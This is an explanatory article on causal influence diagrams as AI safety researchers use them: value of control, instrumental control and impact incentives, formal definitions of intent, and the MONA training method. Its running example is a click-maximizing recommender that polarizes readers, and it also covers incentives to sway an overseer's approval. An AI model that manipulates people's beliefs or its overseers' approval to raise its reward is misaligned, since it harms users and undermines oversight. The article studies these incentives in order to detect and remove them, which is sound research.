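# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to manipulate people

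## What is a causal influence diagram, and how is a person drawn in one?

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem that shows what an agent can choose, what it is trying to achieve, and the causes and effects that connect the two. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system would benefit from changing, ideally before anyone builds or trains it. Some of those parts may be in people's minds. For example, a recommender system picks posts for someone to read, and the posts may shift her opinions, which affect whether she clicks.

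*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when decision analysts wanted a single figure to replace unwieldy decision trees. Arrows in those diagrams did not have to stand for causes. Judea Pearl's work on causality gave causal arrows a precise meaning, and the statistician Philip Dawid combined the two approaches in 2002. Analysts had used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal ones to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training pushes it toward an objective.

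### Nodes and arrows

The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle, represents something the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond or an octagon, represents a number the agent tries to maximize. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their sum. Every other node is a chance node, though it need not be random. For example, a reader's opinion is a chance node even in a model where the posts she sees completely determine it.

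Most arrows stand for causal influence, which one can test by intervening. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses a garden sprinkler as an example. Turning on the sprinkler today would change how green the grass is tomorrow, so an arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. Painting the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today, so no arrow runs the other way. Information can flow in both directions, so green grass is evidence that the sprinkler was on even though the grass didn't cause that.

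Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node show what information the agent has when it chooses. They are called information links, and modelers usually draw them dashed or dotted. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with a person in it. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active she is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity has an arrow to step count and another to fitness, but only step count has an arrow to the decision. A person's opinions are often like physical activity in this example, because they matter to the outcome but the system observes them only indirectly.

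Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is a stronger assumption than drawing one. An arrow from posts to opinion allows for a direct effect, but that effect may be tiny, occur only in rare circumstances, or even be exactly zero. Omitting the arrow rules out any direct effect, whatever numbers someone later fills in. Shachter describes the same asymmetry for networks of probabilities in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, and gives an example of an arrow wrongly omitted. For years, the accepted model of contract bidding contained a hidden assumption that, once a firm knows its own bid, its competitors' bids provide no further information about the contract's value. Analysts found the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast. A proof that a system has nothing to gain from influencing a person also depends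 on missing arrows.

### From a graph to a model

A graph has no numbers in it, so calculating anything requires a model that fits the graph. The standard kind is Pearl's structural causal model, which has two groups of variables. Endogenous variables are the ones in the drawing. Exogenous variables represent everything the modeler has not drawn, such as the reader's mood or the time of day, and each endogenous variable has one. A function computes each endogenous variable's value from its parents in the graph (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own exogenous variable. The exogenous variables are independent of one another, and all the randomness is in their probability distribution. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine the value of every endogenous variable.

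A structural causal influence model is a structural causal model without a function for the decision node. It consists of a causal influence diagram, the exogenous variables with their distribution, and a function for every other node. The agent supplies the missing function, called the policy, which is its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes, possibly with the help of a random draw. Adding a policy $\pi$ turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, so all the usual causal calculations apply. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$.

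Everitt and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a recommender that shows either political or apolitical posts. A close variant, with invented numbers, is enough for most of what follows. The decision $D$ is whether to show a reader calm or inflammatory posts. Her opinion $O$ ends up either moderate or polarized. The utility $U$ is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. Arrows run from posts to opinion, from posts to click, and from opinion to click. Calm posts leave her opinion moderate and inflammatory posts always polarize it. The probability that she clicks depends on both:

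| Posts shown | Reader's opinion | Probability of a click (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Moderate | 0.50 |
| Inflammatory | Moderate | 0.40 |
| Calm | Polarized | 0.75 |
| Inflammatory | Polarized | 0.70 |

On these numbers, readers of either opinion prefer calm posts. Polarized readers simply click more on everything.

The agent here observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy is either a choice of calm or inflammatory posts or a weighted coin toss between them. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, states the general rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities of the outcomes that would follow from carrying it out. Calm posts leave the reader moderate and yield 0.50, while inflammatory posts polarize her and yield 0.70. An agent that maximizes clicks therefore shows inflammatory posts. A coin toss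 would yield a weighted average of the two values, so it cannot do better. The agent cannot get 0.75, the largest number in the table, because calm posts never polarize anyone in this model.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one of the functions in the model and leaves the others alone. The simplest kind sets a variable to a constant. For example, $\mathrm{do}(O = \text{moderate})$ removes the rule by which posts shape opinion and fixes the opinion at moderate, whatever the posts are. A soft intervention uses a different rule instead of a constant. Both kinds change how the altered variable responds to the variables with arrows into it, but leave its effects on later variables unchanged.

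When a model includes an agent, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agent can respond to it. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards. Suppose an intervention holds every reader's opinion at moderate. If the recommender has already committed to inflammatory posts, its click rate falls to 0.40. If it can still choose its policy knowing about the intervention, it switches to calm posts, which get a click rate of 0.50.

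Questions about influence through a person call for one more device. The recommender's choice reaches the click by two routes, directly and by way of the reader's opinion. To separate them, one has to ask what would happen if the choice acted along one route as it actually does and along the other as a different choice would have. The answer is a nested counterfactual: the value a variable would take if one of its causes behaved as under a different decision while all else stayed as it was. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the reader would have after posts $d$. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is then the click outcome when the posts stay as they are but the opinion takes the value $O_d$. Written out for a given setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables,

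$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

For the recommender that shows inflammatory posts, we set $d$ to calm. We first run the model with calm posts, which leave the reader with a moderate opinion. We then return to the inflammatory posts but insert that moderate opinion, and the chance of a click is 0.40 instead of the actual 0.70. With the moderate opinion, inflammatory posts do worse than calm ones, so their whole advantage comes from changing the reader's opinion. Formal definitions of an incentive to influence someone build on comparisons of this kind.

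In this small model, the nested counterfactual gives the same number as fixing everyone's opinion at moderate. The numbers would differ if people reacted differently, for example if calm posts left a few readers polarized. The nested counterfactual would keep those readers polarized and count them at 0.70, while fixing everyone's opinion would make them moderate too.

The calculation also shows why every arrow has to be causal. Since opinion in the example follows the posts exactly, one could remove the arrow from opinion to click and let clicks depend on posts alone, at 0.50 for calm and 0.70 for inflammatory. The new diagram makes the same predictions as the old one for every policy the recommender could adopt, but its nested counterfactual is 0.70 instead of 0.40, because opinion no longer affects clicks. Everitt and colleagues make this point with an abstract pair of diagrams, and observe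 that both would have counted as causal under earlier, weaker standards for influence diagrams. Which diagram is right cannot be determined from the recommender's click logs, because they never include a moderate reader looking at inflammatory posts. The 0.40 therefore has to come from an experiment or an assumption.

Some counterfactuals also depend on how the model generates the click probabilities from a function and an exogenous variable, which can be done in more than one way. One is to give each reader a number drawn evenly from 1 to 100 and have her click whenever the number is no higher than the percentage in the table. Suppose a reader saw inflammatory posts and clicked. Would she have clicked on calm ones? Her number must be 70 or lower, and a click on calm posts needs 50 or lower, so the answer is yes with probability 5/7, about 0.71. If the model instead gives her a separate,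 unrelated number for each row of the table, the probability is 0.50. Both versions reproduce the table exactly. The average of 0.40 computed above is also the same in both, because it depends only on the table and on the independence of the exogenous variables, but the answers about what a particular person would have done can differ.

This is one reason some statisticians prefer not to use such functions. Dawid (2014) uses neither deterministic functions nor potential responses (variables like $O_d$) in his own approach to causal inference, which he considers more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically. Hammond and colleagues, who do use the functions, concede that deterministic relationships are often hard to establish in practice. But the functions make it possible to ask counterfactual questions, and on their account intent, harm and fairness all depend on such questions.

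### Putting a person in the diagram

To represent a person, the modeler picks out the person's features that matter to the problem and gives each one a node. The diagram has no special symbol for people.

A person's belief becomes a variable whose values are the things she might take to be true. For example, if a sales assistant tells a customer about a car, one node might represent whether the customer thinks the car is safe. Arrows run into that node from the assistant's statement and from whatever the customer can check for herself, and another runs from it to her purchase. A preference becomes a variable for what she wants, such as how much she cares about price compared with comfort. An arrow from the agent's decision to that node means the agent may change what she wants as well as serve it. In the recommender example, the single node for opinion represents both her beliefs and her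 preferences, which is convenient but fairly crude.

Feedback is something the person does, such as a click, a rating, or an overseer's approval. Its place in the diagram depends on its use. If the objective counts clicks, the click is the utility node. If a reward is computed from a rating, the rating is a chance node with an arrow to the utility node. If the system observes the rating before its next decision, an information link runs from the rating to that decision.

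People also change over time. A user's opinions affect which posts she gets, and the posts affect her opinions, but the graph may not contain loops, so the modeler has to draw her more than once. Everitt and colleagues' fuller recommender diagram has one node for the user's original opinions, another for the system's model of them, and a third for her opinions after the posts have influenced them. For a recommender that runs for months, a modeler can either draw a long chain of such nodes or treat the recommender's entire policy as one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that with the second option, one can no longer tell which of the many choices an incentive belongs to.

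Drawing a person with chance nodes also treats her as passive, because her reactions follow a rule that stays the same however the system behaves. If a reader notices that the recommender is baiting her and starts withholding clicks to change what it recommends, she is pursuing her own aims and needs decision and utility nodes. The diagram is then a causal game, which is a causal influence diagram with several agents, and results proved for a single decision do not automatically apply to it.

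The modeler makes all of these choices, and the mathematics starts from them. Commenting on the post by Hammond and colleagues, one reader objected that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables before anyone can speak of causes. The reply was that causality is indeed relative to a choice of variables, and that each variable should come with a well-defined way to measure it and a well-defined way to set it. Both are easy to specify for a sprinkler but hard for an opinion. A survey answer and a guess from browsing history may differ for the same person, in which case they are two variables. A modeler can easily write down an intervention that sets her opinion to moderate while she goes on reading inflammatory posts, but it is hard to say what anyone would have to do to her to bring that about.

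## When does a diagram show an incentive to change someone's beliefs or preferences?

A recommender that could set a reader's opinion at will might collect more clicks than one that can only choose her posts. Decision analysts call this possible gain the value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could gain utility by setting that variable freely, whether or not it is able to. In symbols, the value of controlling a variable $X$ is the difference

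$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

The second term is the best the agent can do with the existing rule for $X$. In the first, the agent also chooses $g^X$, a new rule for $X$ that takes the same inputs. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a simple case. A player earns 1 for correctly guessing how an unbiased coin has landed and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 0.5. If she could also decide how the coin lands, she would always earn 1, so the value of controlling the coin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

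In the recommender example, the best available click rate is 0.70. If the recommender could set the reader's opinion directly, it would make her polarized and then show her calm posts, for a click rate of 0.75. The value of controlling her opinion is therefore 0.05.

In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues counted any variable with positive value of control as one the agent had an incentive to intervene on. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this overstates what drives an agent's choices. On that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when no move would do it. Similarly, if polarized readers click more, a recommender would do better with readers who were polarized before they first opened the app, but no post it shows can change those original opinions. In the fuller recommender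 diagram of Everitt and colleagues, every node except the decision can have positive value of control, including the user's original opinions.

The graph alone determines which variables can be worth controlling. An analyst first deletes any information link that cannot help the agent choose, then looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. In a later post, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, because it affects the grass. He would gain nothing from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, because the newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision, and it contains nothing that helps him decide.

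### Adding what the agent can do

To find the variables that an agent might actually use, one has to ask what its decision does to a variable and what that change is then worth. The nested counterfactual combines the two. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on $X$, for an agent that has observed $z$, by a condition that every optimal policy $\pi^*$ must meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid z] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid z].$$

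The right side is the expected utility when the agent behaves optimally. The left side is the same expectation with $X$ as it would have been under another decision $d$. The definition does not specify how to choose $d$, but in the 2020 version by Carey and colleagues, one alternative decision that makes the two sides differ is enough.

The recommender observes nothing before it chooses, so there is nothing to condition on. Its only optimal policy is to show inflammatory posts. With $d$ set to calm posts, the two sides are the 0.40 and 0.70 calculated earlier. They differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinion.

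To picture this, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility. For the recommender, the first copy is the set of posts that shapes the reader's opinion, and the second is the set she sees when she decides whether to click.

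In the study of mediation, which examines how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, Pearl calls this quantity the natural indirect effect. In the example, replacing inflammatory posts with calm ones has a natural indirect effect on clicks, through opinion, of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. An instrumental control incentive exists when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect through $X$.

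Inflammatory posts gain 0.30 by changing the reader's opinion but lose 0.10 because readers with a moderate opinion like them less than calm posts. Their net advantage over calm posts is therefore only 0.20. A recommender that lost its influence over opinions would lose only that 0.20, because it could switch to calm posts.

The condition has to hold for every optimal policy. Suppose the recommender has a third option, a puzzle that doesn't affect opinions and gets a click rate of exactly 0.70 from everyone. Showing the puzzle is then also optimal, and under that policy the reader's opinion doesn't affect clicks. This one policy is enough to remove the incentive, even though polarizing the reader would get just as many clicks. If the puzzle's click rate falls to 0.69, inflammatory posts are again the only optimal choice and the incentive returns. Training that reaches only a nearly optimal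 policy could produce one that shows either, so the formal answer can change abruptly while the practical risk hardly changes.

### The path criterion and its proof

Checking the definition directly requires numbers that designers seldom have, but Everitt and colleagues show that designers can answer part of the question from the graph alone. They say that a diagram admits an incentive if at least one model that fits the diagram has that incentive. They prove that a diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node.

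In the fuller recommender diagram, only the user's influenced opinions and her clicks lie on such a path. (A utility node counts as part of a path that ends at it.) Her original opinions do not, because no arrow runs from the posts to them. They still have value of control but cannot have an instrumental control incentive.

Safety arguments rely on the "only if" half because it lets a designer rule out an incentive. The proof takes any policy and any model that fits the diagram.

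1. Suppose no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Then either $D$ has no directed path to $X$, or $X$ has no directed path to any utility node. If both paths existed, joining them would give the path we assumed was absent.
2. If $D$ has no path to $X$, the decision does not enter the calculation of $X$ at any stage. For every setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. The nested counterfactual then replaces $X$ with the value it already had, so utility stays the same.
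3. If $X$ has no path to a utility node, the decision may well change $X$, but $X$ does not enter the calculation of utility. Whatever value we insert, utility stays the same.
4. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. Two quantities that agree in every setting also have the same average, whatever the agent has observed, so the inequality in the definition cannot hold.

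The argument depends only on which arrows are missing from the diagram. It does not require the policy to be optimal, so a poorly trained agent cannot gain any of the diagram's utility through $X$ either.

To prove the "if" half, Everitt and colleagues construct a model that has the incentive whenever the path exists. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, that 0 passes down the path and utility falls from 1 to 0. In the recommender's case, this is a world in which inflammatory posts always polarize readers, who click exactly when they are polarized. Real readers may be nothing like that, but the diagram permits it. Therefore, no test that uses only the graph could correctly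 rule out the incentive for more variables than this one does.

A diagram usually represents a person with more than one node, and checking each node separately against the model's numbers can miss an incentive. Suppose a post both frightens a reader and convinces her of a rumor, and either effect is enough to make her click. If we undo only one effect, she still clicks because of the other. Neither variable therefore has an instrumental control incentive, although the post works entirely by changing her. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which would catch this case because undoing both effects changes the outcome. A set meets the graphical test if a path runs through at least one of its members.

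### What a path leaves open

If the path is missing, there is no incentive under any choice of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram, but the presence of the path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if readers' opinions have no effect on how often they click, a path that relies on the arrow from opinion to click creates no incentive. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests that a proof might follow the known result that variables are statistically dependent in almost all models where the graph allows them to be.

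The path also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. A recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing users' opinions has the same diagram as one that gets all its clicks that way. To compare them, a designer needs to know how strong each causal relationship is. With enough experimental data, the designer could calculate the effects directly, without the graph.

Even when the numbers are specified, the incentive has no direction, because the definition requires only that two expected utilities differ. Suppose polarized readers in the recommender example click on inflammatory posts at a rate of 0.45 instead of 0.70. Calm posts are now optimal, with a click rate of 0.50, and every reader stays moderate. But if we keep the calm posts and replace readers' opinion with the one inflammatory posts would have caused, the click rate rises to 0.75. Since 0.75 differs from 0.50, the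 recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though its best policy polarizes nobody. The incentive shows that the recommender's effect on opinion matters to its utility, but whether and how it changes a person depends on the options it has.

The diagram also does not separate good influence from bad. A tutoring program can raise a student's test score by helping her understand fractions, and a sales assistant can sell a car by misleading a customer into thinking it is safe. In both cases, the path runs from what the system tells someone, through what she believes, to the outcome the system is rewarded for. An objective that rewards test scores should give the tutor an incentive to change the student's beliefs, because teaching consists of changing beliefs. Distinguishing good influence from bad requires further definitions, including those of intention and deception,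 and the standard formal account of intention uses the same path criterion.

### Influence that serves no purpose

A system can also change people without gaining anything from the change. Suppose that inflammatory posts get a click rate of 0.70 and calm posts 0.50, whatever the reader's opinion. The diagram then has no arrow from opinion to click. The recommender still shows inflammatory posts, and readers still end up polarized, but there is no instrumental control incentive on their opinions. Their polarization is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes but not as a means to utility, though this leaves them no better off.

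The 2020 paper's terminology did not make the distinction clear. It called the incentive a "control incentive" and proposed a redesigned click objective to remove it. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that a system with the redesigned objective might still manipulate people. Carey and colleagues agreed in the comments that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, as a side effect of pursuing its true objective. They said they had added the word "instrumental" in the version published in 2021 to distinguish instrumental control from control as a side effect. Armstrong welcomed the name but thought the danger went further, because a system might learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. Another commenter pointed out that a recommender can only choose among the posts it has,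 so if all of them change opinions, readers' opinions will change however it chooses.

Carey later gave a name to the broader worry. An impact incentive exists when optimal behavior moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whatever the reason. The modeler has to supply a baseline policy $\pi'$, a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, some setting $\varepsilon$ gives

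$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\!\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c,$$

where $W^{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ when the agent follows $\pi$. (The thesis restricts $W$ to variables that the decision cannot affect, which looks like a slip, because the theorem that follows needs the opposite.)

The graphical test is correspondingly looser. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to some utility node. The two paths need not share any node except the decision. The first path is necessary because otherwise $W$ would be the same under every policy. Without the second, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero.

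The recommender whose readers click regardless of opinion has an impact incentive on opinion if the baseline is calm posts, because its best policy turns moderate readers into polarized ones, but it has none if the baseline is inflammatory posts. The right baseline for a person is rarely obvious. One of Carey's diagrams uses inert posts, which do not change what the user thinks. But someone who reads anything over several months will probably change her mind about something, so a baseline of no change may not accurately describe her life without the recommender.

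Instrumental control is also sometimes welcome. Designers could penalize the recommender for every reader whose opinion moves away from the baseline. Carey observes that the penalty itself creates a path from opinion to utility, which gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive to hold opinions where they are. He suggests that designers may want this if political content creators are pushing readers toward extremism and the recommender ought to resist them.

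### Several decisions in a row

The theorem covers one decision, but most systems that deal with people make many. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gave an example of how the decisions interact. A recommender lines up five posts, and the reader sees each one only if she clicked on the one before. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post only 40 percent of the time, but if she does, it changes her opinion of pandas and she clicks on every panda post that follows. Five cat posts therefore average about 0.97 clicks, and five panda posts average 2.

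Whether the first choice comes with an incentive to change her opinion depends on the later choices. Making her enthusiastic about pandas helps a lot if the other four posts are about pandas, but not at all if they are about cats. Carey makes the same point with a two-digit combination lock, where the second digit matters only if the first is correct. He therefore analyzes one decision at a time, after filling in policies for all the others. An incentive might be present for every way of filling them in, for every optimal way, for some optimal way, or for at least one way of any kind, and each of these conditions implies the next.

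To rule out an incentive, a designer only has to rule out the weakest of the four senses, and Carey shows that the single-decision criterion is enough for this. The designer turns every other decision into a chance node and looks for a path as before. If there is none, the incentive is absent in all four senses. Information links into those other decisions now count as ordinary arrows, so a path can run through the agent's own later behavior, as when a system puts a user in a mood that it can detect and exploit the next day.

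*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which scores each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has paths to every later state and reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, the paths reach only the state immediately after the action, the immediate reward, and the approval. This removes the incentive to set up rewards many steps later, but not the incentive on approval. If the modeler adds a node between the action and the approval for the overseer's impression of the action, the criterion allows an incentive on that too.

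The criterion misses some cases because another part of the system adapts. In an actor-critic system, an actor picks actions and a critic scores them, and training adjusts the critic's scores to match the reward that follows. If we treat the actor as the agent and the score as its utility, the path from action to score does not pass through the state of the world, so by the criterion there is no incentive to influence the state. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which states lead to reward. Carey describes a similar system and credits the example to Paul Christiano. The incentive appears if a modeler draws that system as one agent pursuing reward, but not if the modeler draws only the part that maximizes the learned score, even though the physical system is the same.

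A recommender could easily be built to pick whichever post has the highest predicted long-term engagement, using predictions fitted to what earlier readers did after their opinions had shifted. The diagram of that single choice would have no path through the reader's opinion, but the predictions would already include the clicks gained by changing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision criterion only when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention under study. This recommender's predictions do adapt, because engineers keep refitting them to new data.

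## When is that influence intended, and when is it deception or manipulation?

An instrumental control incentive is a property of the optimal policies for an objective. A deployed recommender may follow a different policy, perhaps because it had too little training data or learned a strategy that was only fairly good. If it polarizes its readers, the incentive alone doesn't show whether it does so to get clicks or as a by-product of something else. Intent depends on the policy the system actually follows and why it follows that policy rather than another.

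One way to tell whether an agent intends an effect is to ask whether it would still act if the effect were going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would stop if the plants were certain to grow without her, so she intends to make them grow. In another example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

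### From trolley problems to causal models

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) introduced the formal version of this test to explain how people judge one another in trolley problems, where someone can throw a switch to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. The paper represents the choice as an influence diagram and solves it for the best policy. The agent's intention is then the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change that policy, together with the values the agent foresees for them.

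If we remove the nodes for the man on the side track, the agent still throws the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. If we remove the nodes for the five people, the agent leaves the switch alone, because throwing it would only kill the man. In the loop variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. The model implies that the agent in this variant intends to hit him but does not intend to kill him. People judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop variant, and the usual explanation is this difference in intention.

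Removing a node from the middle of a diagram leaves it unclear what the nodes after it should respond to. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adapts the test to structural causal models and fixes variables instead of removing them. To test whether an agent that takes action $a$ intends to affect a set of variables, we fix those variables at the values $a$ would produce and check whether a different action $a'$ now does at least as well as $a$. If it does, and no smaller set would have been enough, the agent intends to affect those variables by doing $a$.

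The test has to allow sets because an agent may have several reasons, each sufficient. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he would gain from either death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would not plant it only if both deaths were already guaranteed, so he intends both. Requiring the smallest set excludes effects he doesn't care about.

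The alternatives need limits too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare $a$ only with the actions in a reference set, and they show why with a philanthropist called Daniel. One program would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to Daniel and running either program costs him 1, so he picks the first, which is worth 8, over the second, which is worth 6. If 5 schools were guaranteed, the second program would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch to it. So if the reference set contains both the second program and doing nothing, the schools alone pass the test, and by that test Daniel does not intend to support the clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither guarantee is enough by itself but the two together are, so he intends to support both, which seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest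 using a natural default, or whatever society regards as the moral choice, and accept that people may disagree about the right model.

### The 2024 definition

So far the test identifies a variable the agent intended to influence, such as whether the reader is polarized, but not which value the agent wanted it to take. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, the agent intends the best value the variable could take given the chosen action. Ward and colleagues show that this definition can give badly wrong results. They describe a recommender that shows addictive videos to increase watch time. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender, though the recommender can't cause it. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when she is asleep.

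Their own definition guarantees an effect in some settings of the exogenous variables and leaves it alone in others. An agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $\varepsilon$, relative to a reference set $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ of policies it could have followed instead, if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that contains $\mathbf{O}$, and each variable $Y$ in it has a set of settings $w^Y$. The setting $\varepsilon$ belongs to the set $w^O$ of every variable $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$.
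2. Some policy $\hat{\pi}$ in $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid W}\big].$$
3. Both $\mathbf{Y}$ and every $w^Y$ are minimal, so no proper subsets of them satisfy condition 2.

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if the intended effects were guaranteed. The subscript $\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid W$ means that each variable $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$ in the settings $w^Y$, and follows its usual function in all other settings. The sleeping user is no longer a problem, because she would count as watching under any policy. Guaranteeing that outcome adds nothing to the right side, so her setting is not in any minimal set.

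The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

### Does the recommender intend to polarize its readers?

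In the running example, the recommender shows inflammatory posts and gets a click rate of 0.70. Its only alternative, calm posts, would get 0.50. If all readers were going to end up polarized anyway, calm posts would get 0.75. That is at least 0.70, so condition 2 holds when $\mathbf{Y}$ contains just the reader's opinion. It fails when we guarantee nothing, because 0.50 is less than 0.70. The recommender therefore intends to polarize readers.

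Condition 3 also determines which readers the recommender intends to polarize. Suppose, as before, that each reader has a number from 1 to 100 and clicks if that number is no higher than the percentage in the table. Readers numbered 1 to 50 click on calm posts whatever their opinion, and those above 75 never do. Guaranteeing polarization therefore increases clicks on calm posts only for the 25 numbers from 51 to 75. Guaranteeing it for any 20 of these is enough to raise the click rate from 0.50 to 0.70, so each minimal set of settings consists of 20 of those 25 numbers. The recommender polarizes everyone, but by the definition it intends to polarize only the quarter of its readers numbered 51 to 75.

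The click rates alone aren't enough to determine that fraction. If each reader instead has a separate number for each row of the table, the fraction is the share of readers who would click on calm posts if polarized but not if moderate, which is 0.75 × 0.50, or 37.5 percent. Under the definition, both versions lead to the same conclusion about whether the policy aims at polarization, but they can lead to different conclusions about a particular person.

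By this test, the earlier recommender, whose readers click regardless of opinion, does not intend to polarize them. Even if polarization were guaranteed, calm posts would get only 0.50 against 0.70 for inflammatory ones, so the recommender would have no reason to switch to calm posts. Polarization is therefore a side effect, even if the recommender predicts it with certainty. Lawyers also have a broader notion, indirect intent, that covers almost certain side effects. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so their test does not count polarization as intended when a recommender knowingly causes it but gains nothing by it.

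The answer also depends on the reference policies. Suppose the recommender could also have shown the puzzle from the previous section, which readers of every opinion click on equally often. The table compares inflammatory posts, at 0.70, with one alternative at a time:

| Reference policy | Click rate as things are | Click rate with polarization guaranteed | Does the recommender intend to polarize? |
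|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Puzzle, slightly less popular | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Puzzle, equally popular | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |

If the puzzle is as popular as the inflammatory posts, recommending it does just as well, even with no outcomes guaranteed. The smallest sufficient set is therefore empty, so relative to the puzzle, the recommender doesn't intend any outcome, not even clicks.

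The result for the less popular puzzle is harder to accept. Inflammatory posts get more clicks than the puzzle only because they polarize readers, since moderate readers would click on them at a rate of just 0.40. But guaranteeing polarization would not raise the puzzle's click rate, so by this test the recommender does not intend to polarize readers. A company defending its recommender could choose the puzzle as the reference policy and get a favorable verdict. Adding calm posts to the reference set reverses that verdict, because one suitable alternative is enough to establish intent.

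### How intent relates to the incentive

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of $O$, the diagram must contain a directed path from the decision through $O$ to a utility node. As in the earlier proof for incentives, the reason is that without such a path, guaranteeing the value of $O$ cannot affect utility, so $O$ cannot belong to a minimal set. Conversely, any diagram with such a path has some choice of functions and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of $O$.

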